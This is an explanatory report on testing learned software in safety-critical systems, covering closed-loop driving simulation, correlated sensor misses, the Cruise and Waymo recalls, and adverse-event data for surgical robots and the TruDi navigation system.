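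How much errors grew also depended on location. Most models steered back after drifting on straight roads, but inside junctions a heading error of a few degrees could keep growing. A test team that measured recovery only on straight roads would have missed the problem at junctions.

DAgger helped a great deal as part of a training programme that raised one model's pass rate in AlpaSim from 19 to 76 percent. Further training on deliberate deviations was less successful. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such deviations, while a version trained equally long without the new data recovered from 14, but it completed no more of its ordinary turns.

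*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared six driving policies at a site that was new to them. Neither open-loop error nor NAVSIM rank reliably predicted how the policies drove near pedestrians there, with correlations no stronger than 0.43.

### Misses that come together

A car can tolerate a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame, because another frame of the same person arrives a tenth of a second later. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of the frames that contain one, and the misses are independent, the probability of 20 misses in a row, or two seconds without a detection, is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero.

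Now suppose the detector finds everyone except people pushing bicycles, who make up 1 percent of pedestrians and are in view for as long as anyone else. Its miss rate per frame is still 1 percent, but it misses a person pushing a bicycle in all 20 frames, so one pedestrian in 100 goes undetected for the full two seconds. The two detectors have the same accuracy per frame, but only the first is safe to combine with a planner that waits for the next frame.

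Correlation also weakens backup sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss a proportion *p* of pedestrians, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both miss the same person is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01 and no correlation, the chance that both detectors fail is one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about one in 900. Heavy rain could cause such a correlation by affecting both sensors, as could training both detectors on data that lacks the same kind of person.

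Testers can look for correlated misses by measuring the longest run of missed frames for each person instead of counting errors per frame. This change is easy and useful, but it works only for people who appear in the test data.

### Parts that meet their requirements

A combination of parts can be unsafe even when no single part makes a large error. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) might have to stop within 40 metres once a pedestrian comes into view. The detector has 0.4 seconds to find the person. The tracker then needs 0.6 seconds of uninterrupted detections to confirm that the person is real, and the planner and brakes together take another 0.5 seconds. The car covers 22.5 metres in those 1.5 seconds and needs about 16 more to stop, so it meets the requirement by about 1.5 metres.

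Suppose the detector loses the person for one frame just before the tracker confirms the detection. Both components meet their specifications, because the detector is allowed an occasional miss and the tracker is designed to restart after a gap. But the restart adds 0.6 seconds, so the car travels another nine metres and stops after about 48 metres. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software performed a similar reset, discarding the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her classification.

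Whether a command is safe also depends on the situation. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) lists the circumstances in which openpilot, a driver-assistance program, could cause a hazard by accelerating or braking. Braking is necessary when the car is closing in on the one in front, but braking to a stop when the gap is long and isn't shrinking could cause a collision from behind. In one of the paper's simulations, faulty radar data led the car to brake too briefly and then accelerate into the vehicle ahead. Its commands would have passed a test that only checked whether each one was within the permitted range.

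Planning and control can be mismatched in the same way. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a planned path can score well in open loop even if it would be hard for the controller to follow. Adjusting the paths to be easier to follow was enough to win a closed-loop driving competition.

### Replacing a conventional controller with a learned one

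Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared conventional and learned controllers in the same machines. They used the falsification tool S-TaLiRo, which automatically searches for inputs that make a system break a requirement. One requirement for a wind turbine was that the blade angle θ stay at or below 14.2 between 30 and 630 seconds. Such a tool can treat the smallest value of 14.2 − θ during that period as a safety margin and keep changing the inputs to reduce it. A negative margin means the turbine has broken the requirement.

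The researchers tested eight requirements across three systems: a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. They ran each search 30 times, with up to 300 simulations per search. According to their text, the tool found violations of seven requirements with the conventional controllers and five with the learned ones, but their results table lists eight and six. On average, 26.25 of the 30 searches succeeded against a conventional controller and 18.25 against a learned one.

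Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the tool works less well on learned controllers. But the tool would also find fewer violations if those controllers rarely broke their requirements. The requirements came from a competition for such tools, and its organisers had good reason to choose ones that the original controllers could break.

The steam condenser provides the best evidence on this question. The tool made the conventional version fail in all 30 searches, taking 0.2 seconds on average. It also made four learned versions fail in 24 to 29 searches each, taking 73.9 seconds on average. The learned controllers were unsafe by this requirement too, but a tester with only a few seconds might have passed them. The conventional controller may have failed on almost any input and the learned ones on fewer, which would be a real improvement. The difference in times doesn't establish this, because simulating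 the learned versions may also take longer.

The tool found no violations of some requirements in up to 9,000 simulations. The 3/*n* rule can't be used to bound the failure rate here, because the search chose each input in light of earlier results. With 9,000 random inputs, the upper bound would be about one in 3,000. Running both versions on the same random inputs would show which one fails more often. Comparing several search methods with much larger budgets would help show how much the tool missed.

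### How far simulators agree

Nearly all of these closed-loop results come from simulators, which differ from real roads. Their images can lack glare, dirt or fine texture, and their cars may respond to the brakes more promptly than real ones. Other traffic may follow a script or recording regardless of what the tested car does.

In one reassuring comparison, Haq and colleagues found that networks made similar errors on simulated and real images in open-loop tests. But in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and found that the safety violations and the movements of cars and pedestrians differed notably. They recommend using more than one simulator.

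*LaWanle* similarly found that WA-JEPA passed 68 percent of the turns in HUGSIM and 9 percent in AlpaSim. The simulators contain different turns, and a difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap, although another model, garage, did slightly better in AlpaSim. Five models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed 64 percent of turns there and 36 percent elsewhere, so developers may partly be fitting their models to a simulator.

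Gao and colleagues also replayed the original human drives. In Odyssey, the human driver left the drivable area on 11 percent of turns, which suggests that the simulator's road edges, or its rule for judging them, are sometimes too strict. In HUGSIM, the human drive scored 0.88 out of 1 on roads without added vehicles. When the simulator added vehicles, the score fell to 0.15 because a recording can't react to new traffic, so the lower score doesn't measure how well the human drove.

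Results can also disagree because scoring rules differ. Wang and colleagues note that one planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under one set of rules and 73.86 under another in the same simulator. Repeating a test with a different random seed can change the score by about five points. Simulators are still very useful for comparing two versions of a car under identical conditions, but a pass rate from one simulator is weak evidence of the pass rate on a street.

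### The Cruise dragging of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

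Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published the firm's technical review in January 2024. Exponent traced the taxi's actions after the impact to a series of wrong or missing inputs.

| Decision | Input it depended on | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the impact as a side collision | An inaccurate estimate of the woman's position just before impact | The front of the car had hit her |
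| Pull over instead of staying still | The side-collision label | She was under the car |
| Continue the manoeuvre | No tracked person in the way | A side camera showed her legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify or track |
| Stop after about 20 feet | Irregular wheel movement, which the software treated as a vehicle fault | She was obstructing a wheel |

Pulling over after a minor side collision is a sensible rule, because a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash. The software that chose the manoeuvre applied this rule correctly to the label it received. But the label was wrong because of the position estimate, and nothing later corrected it. Even when the car finally stopped, it did so because of a suspected fault in the car, not because of the person underneath.

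Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. This suggests a much simpler rule, that a car should stay still after any collision until someone has looked. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software to keep them stationary after crashes like this one. A rule for all collisions leaves cars blocking the road after harmless bumps, but a rule only for collisions with people would depend on the same perception that failed in San Francisco.

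As in Tempe, engineers could have prevented much of the harm with an ordinary requirement. But to find the problem by testing, they would have had to examine perception, collision detection and the pull-over together, in a scenario where another car throws a person under the taxi.

### System tests and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Conventional validation also tests how components work together, so it would be wrong to claim that engineers ignore interactions. *DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware-in-the-loop tests among the traditional methods, and car makers have long tested complete vehicles on tracks. Hardware-in-the-loop tests catch timing problems, and they can be closed-loop if the simulator responds to the car's commands. A track test with a dummy could reveal the delay caused by the tracker's reset, but only if the detector happened to lose the dummy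 at the wrong moment.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Five hand-written components with four operating modes each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a team can test them all. A learned component may instead pass on a list of several hundred numbers whose individual meanings nobody specified. Even if testers distinguish only "high" and "low" for each number, a list of 256 has about 10⁷⁷ combinations. Most of them will never occur or will make no difference, but engineers have no specification of which ones matter.

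The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to this problem. Yusuf and Gaaloul found that replacing conventional controllers with learned ones raised the average number of relevant connections in eight systems from 274 to 312, but in the lane-keeping system the number fell from 546 to 189. A single network can replace many visible connections with internal ones that are harder to inspect.

Retraining one component can also break a combination that used to work. Suppose a detector reports cyclists as slightly wider than they are, and developers have tuned the planner to pass at a safe distance based on those reports. A retrained detector that reports accurate widths would score better on its own test, but the car would pass closer to cyclists. Developers can reduce such mismatches by training perception and planning together. However, joint training removes some of the boundaries where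 they could test the parts separately, and the end-to-end models in *LaWanle* still failed many turns.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests are also slow because the car's real computer has to run at its normal speed. One test rig running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 219,000 simulated miles a year. More than 1,200 rigs would have to run for a year to cover the 272 million miles needed for a comparison with the US death rate. Software-only simulation is much faster, but it leaves out the hardware.

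Finally, a system test can miss hazards that arise after it ends. In some closed-loop tests, a crash ends the run, and NAVSIM imitates this by scoring a plan zero for an at-fault collision. A test that stops at a crash would have recorded the Cruise taxi hitting the woman but ended before the taxi pulled over. Testers can let the simulation continue, but they then need a realistic model of how a person under a car appears to the car's cameras and affects its wheels.

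## Driverless cars: hazards found after deployment

Waymo validates its software far more thoroughly than the conventional sequence requires, so if dangerous failure modes still reach the road in its cars, a developer that relies on conventional tests alone should expect them too. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five recalls over how its driverless taxis behaved in traffic. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns all the affected cars and can update their software remotely, so a recall rarely takes them off the road.

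### How Waymo validates a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a process that begins with hazard analysis and continues with tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Before opening service in a new operational design domain, Waymo considers all the results together and relies partly on engineering judgement. It now also uses the reactive simulations and the AI model for spotting bad driving described earlier.

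NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes Waymo's account of how it manages software after approval. New software reaches the fleet in stages, so a version first released on 20 August 2025 was not in wide use until mid-September. Staff monitor the cars in service, and a Field Safety Committee reviews worrying events. The committee can order an urgent update outside the normal schedule or restrict where the cars drive, while a Safety Board decides on recalls. When the software cannot determine what to do with enough confidence, the car can send questions about the scene to a remote assistance agent, a person who answers from an office.

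Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, 16 years after Google started the project. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that engineering director Pierre Kreitmann named construction, police activity, hydroplaning and crashed vehicles among the hazards. He said engineers had studied all these cases deeply and made sure the cars could handle them. Three of the five recalls involved construction, closed freeway lanes or police directing traffic.

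| Recall | Cars | Hazard | Known events | After the first measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past a stopped school bus | 12 citations | More violations; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flood water | At least 2 | Service paused in Georgia and Texas |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 | Seven of the 13 events |
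| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 | Three of the 11 events |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Apparently 4,488 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | 1 collision | Too early to judge |

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the signals were still active.

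The recall report traces this to two pieces of software, each with a sensible purpose. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The August 2025 release then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it move off. According to Waymo, the older feature had not caused this behavior before the change.

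Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, but Waymo linked it to the defect only later. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, near children who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of a Waymo passing a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably done this before. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events.

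Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by then. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one in which a student was still in the road.

The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises federal investigators' detailed description of one case. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent wrongly answered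 "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms.

This was the same hazard with a different failure mode. Waymo may have fully fixed the software conflict it found in October, but that fix could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. A test of the car alone, with a simulated agent who always answered correctly, would have missed this failure too.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The monthly rate could still have fallen, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the agency's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing hides the total number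 of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo told Reuters (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*) that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

Waymo knew of the hazard, since it had written special rules for school buses, but it did not know that its new prediction software would conflict with one of those rules. A rough calculation suggests that a small test could easily have missed the problem. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars met "thousands" of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week during the autumn, they met about 14,000 in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or about 1,200 for each citation. At that rate, 100 staged encounters would have had a 92 percent chance of producing no violations. The true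 failure rate was higher, because many violations bring no citation. A test that deliberately reproduced the conflict would also have found it much sooner.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. It slowed down but still drove in. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water. Driving into it can cause a loss of control.

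The sensors worked, but the decision about how to respond to their warning was wrong, so a better detector for unfamiliar conditions would not have helped.

Waymo responded the same day by excluding more roads and weather conditions from its operating domain. These restrictions are described in the filing as "additional", which implies that some were already in place. Waymo had also had an earlier warning on 4 April, when, according to Traffic Technology Today, another of its empty cars had to be pulled from high water. The chronology in the recall report does not include that event.

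The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The recall report covered faster roads, so some of these streets may have been outside the new limits. On any street the limits did cover, the weather controls or maps must have failed to keep the cars away. A street can flood within minutes, which leaves little time to exclude it.

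Waymo knew that floods were dangerous and underestimated how often its cars would reach one, or how badly they would respond.

### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Construction crews had planned these closures. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had taken measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

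On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a passenger whose car sped up among the signs and flashing lights while police chased it. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

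In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes, which could occur together. A car could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could enter the zone because it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The new software was meant to recognise zones better, treat them as more important and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote agents more ways to help. The cars started returning to freeways on 25 June.

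The improvement did not last through the autumn. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three of the cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

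Waymo narrowed its operating domain again to keep its cars away from closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks three days later, on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The department said the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. It will lift the ban only after Waymo shows its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

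Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets and filed recall 26E086. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, and its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets.

Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, including five in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the error until somebody intervenes. The 24 freeway events therefore amount to fewer than 24 independent observations. A repeated error is also easier to notice, which may be one reason Waymo reacted within a day in May.

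Construction zones are a known hazard that every freeway driver meets, and Waymo had named them before launch. Evidently, neither its initial tests nor the tests of its corrections represented them well enough.

### Police officers directing traffic

The second November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. One of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *NHTSA SGO crash report*, published by Platform Aeronaut, probably describes the same event. It records an 8 mph collision in Austin that damaged property, with no reported injuries.

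A person would remember the officer's instruction after a lorry passed between them, but the car's software apparently did not keep it. Uber's software in Tempe similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. A test in which the officer stayed in view could have missed the problem.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Too little time has passed since then to judge whether it works.

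### Unknown hazards and underestimated ones

None of the five recalls revealed a hazard that nobody had thought of. An experienced driver asked to list the dangers of city traffic would probably name school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers within a few minutes. A critic could fairly say that Waymo needed more tests of ordinary situations, and that the recalls are little evidence of undiscovered risk.

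But most of the failure modes, as distinct from the hazards, do seem to have been new to Waymo. The company could know that passing a school bus is dangerous without knowing that a change in prediction would make its cars do it. The same applies to a car losing track of an officer it can no longer see. The flood is a weaker example, because the car slowed for the water and then continued, which a simple test with a flooded lane might have revealed.

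In two of the recalls, two sound rules conflicted and the software gave priority to the wrong one. In one, it prioritized not blocking a bus over waiting for it. In the other, it prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of a construction zone. Each rule would have passed a test on its own.

The failure behind Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, is closer to one nobody had foreseen. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports that two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, in what the company called a "rare scenario". Waymo explained that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and that its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement. Engineers would certainly think of testing with towed vehicles, but few would think of testing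 with one in that position.

Waymo's record therefore supports the conclusion about undiscovered failure modes, although most of them led to familiar hazards. Developers can test for these much more thoroughly, for example by checking how their cars behave around school buses after every change to the prediction software, even though they can't write a test for a situation nobody has imagined, such as the towed pickup.

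### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence in its favour. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compared crash rates over the cars' driverless miles up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that developers must send to NHTSA and matched the human figures by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's rate of crashes between vehicles at intersections with a reported injury was 96 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied.

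Waymo's later figures are similar. In late 2025 it claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians, and by September 2026 it claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes. NPR says analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Ars Technica found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of the crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that a newspaper's analysis of federal data found the rate per million miles was falling.

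These comparisons have limits. Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, and the company supplies the mileage. Human crash figures come largely from police reports, which leave out many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. Underreporting matters less for serious crashes, which the police usually record.

When the freeway service opened, Philip Koopman also told Baron that Waymo had driven too few miles to show a lower death rate, that frequent software changes weaken the link between past and future safety, and that driving at low speed doesn't necessarily predict what happens at high speed. Waymo has since driven more miles, which weakens the first criticism but doesn't remove it. A year of freeway incidents seems to support his point about speed. The data in the peer-reviewed study end months before the public could take a Waymo on a freeway.

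People can judge the same collision differently. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from between vehicles near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If so, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 miles an hour. But that comparison is about reacting in time, and a cautious person might have been driving more slowly to begin with. NHTSA is also examining how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

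### Why a safe average can hide a failure mode

The 12 school bus citations and the 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes involved no crashes, so they had no effect on Waymo's crash rate. They were still dangerous, and the absence of crashes is only weak evidence of how dangerous. Even if the 11 freeway incidents were independent, having no collisions would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision chance of up to 24 percent per incident.

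A failure mode that does cause crashes can also be hard to see in the overall crash rate. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have nine. If a new failure mode causes one more, the reduction falls only from 91 to 90 percent, even though that failure mode now accounts for a tenth of the cars' serious crashes.

An average over different roads can hide more. Suppose that 95 percent of a fleet's miles are on city streets, where it crashes a tenth as often as people do, and 5 percent are on freeways, where it crashes twice as often. If people crash equally often per mile on both, the fleet's overall rate compared with theirs is

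0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195

which is still a reduction of about 80 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that Waymo's cars crash more than people on freeways. But a regulator who saw only the overall rate could not rule it out.

A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver on city streets should care mostly about average risk, which the available evidence suggests is lower with Waymo. An engineer deciding whether to allow the cars on freeways or release new prediction software needs to know about particular failures. California's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways but leave them on city streets reflects this difference.

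### Are the recalls a sign that monitoring works?

Waymo presents its recalls as a normal part of making its cars safer. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls them "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology. The school bus case partly supports this view. Engineers found the cause within weeks of the first known event, and once the update was ready, every car had it within 12 days. Human drivers make the same mistake, as five others did in the Austin case of 12 January, but no regulator can correct thousands of them that quickly.

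Waymo also held itself to a stricter standard than the human average. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding to file the recall.

Koopman reads the same events much less favourably in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He counts school buses, floods and construction zones as three cases in which Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and then had more incidents. He adds that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he accepts that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls. He also asks whether the change to end-to-end learning has made fixes harder. That is possible, but Waymo's filings don't show whether it has, and the school bus conflict involved a designed feature as well as a prediction.

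The repeated failures are the stronger part of his case. Waymo wrote that the school bus update had undergone "successful validation" before release, and the June freeway software had also gone through the company's approval process. Tests of a repair can miss rare situations just as the original tests can. Monitoring found the problems, often quickly, but was much less successful at showing that they were gone.

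Children in Atlanta and road crews near Burlingame were close to cars with faults that Waymo had not yet found or fixed, and nobody had asked them to take part in a test.

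## Surgical robots and AI-guided surgical tools: what tests and injury reports show

Learned software in surgery has no equivalent to the federal record of crashes involving Waymo's cars, which have driven more than 200 million miles. Surgeons steer most surgical robots in hospitals themselves. In some operations, software shows the surgeon where an instrument or an organ is. A few robots carry out steps on their own, but those that follow a learned policy have so far operated mainly on animal organs and a handful of live animals.

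### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, either for the first time or with new capabilities. They graded each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
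| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Also works out a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Operates largely by itself | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is at level 1. Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip replacements, another positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* gives suturing as an example of what level 3 robots can do, but none of these three was intended for suturing.

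Other researchers grade the same machines differently, so a level means little without knowing which scale was used. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4, along with lasers that reshape the cornea and machines that aim radiation at targets in the brain. The gastrointestinal review cited earlier puts most commercial robots at level 0, which Lee and colleagues' scale doesn't have.

A surgical robot can also act autonomously without using machine learning. Once the surgeon has approved the plan, a bone-milling robot follows a programmed sequence, and engineers can measure the finished cut against the plan, so conventional validation suits it fairly well. Moon Surgical's Maestro has a much less drastic task but includes a learned component. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), by an official in the FDA's office for surgical devices, explains that the system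 uses machine learning to recognise instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre of the picture.

Outsiders can't always tell which surgical robots use machine learning. Lee and colleagues found two whose makers had reported it to the FDA. The makers of three others advertised it on their websites, but the FDA's summaries of those robots didn't mention it.

### Robots that the surgeon steers

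The best baseline comes from the years before makers added AI to surgical robots. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. They used their own software to extract details from the free-text descriptions and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period.

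| Problem (some reports fall under several) | Reports | Reported as injuries | Reported as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moving or switching without a command, or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 |

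Most of these are engineering faults of the kind that bench tests and fault injection target, yet thousands still occurred in hospitals. None of the categories covers wrong judgements about anatomy, because these robots made no such judgements. A robot with learned software can have all the same faults and can also misjudge anatomy.

Some injuries had several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an unrecoverable error. The team had too little training for this, and the surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robotic procedure. The operation ran very long and the patient was injured. Testing the electronic part alone would have shown only that the part could fail.

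The combined rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007 onwards, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200. This almost certainly understates the harm during robotic surgery. Individual hospitals had published an average malfunction rate of 3 percent, about six times the rate in the FDA reports, and the lowest complication rate in earlier studies was 2 percent. But many of the reported deaths had little to do with the robot. In a sample of 86, the people who filed the reports attributed half to the inherent risks or complications of surgery.

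Reported death rates also varied widely by type of surgery, from about six per 100,000 operations in gynaecology, urology and general surgery to 52 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. The robots were the same, so most of this difference probably comes from harder operations, sicker patients and less experienced teams. Moving a proven robot into a new type of surgery changes its conditions of use, even if the code stays the same.

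Reports can also increase without the robots getting worse. The FDA received an average of about 550 reports per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and about 1,000 in 2013, but the rate of injuries and deaths hardly changed. The manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013.

The study is old, but a July 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls its data the most comprehensive available. Newer figures for robot-assisted hip replacement look similar. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 problems in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation.

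### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. By then the device had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury.

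According to a Reuters investigation published in February 2026, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events involving the system between late 2021 and November 2025, with at least ten people injured. That is about 25 reports a year, compared with fewer than three a year before that period. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Reportedly, fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

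Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon had operated on them, one in 2022 and the other in 2023. One suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. The other suit alleges that Acclarent's president had pushed for AI "as a marketing tool". The surgeon was a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. He declined to comment, citing patient privacy and the litigation.

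Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

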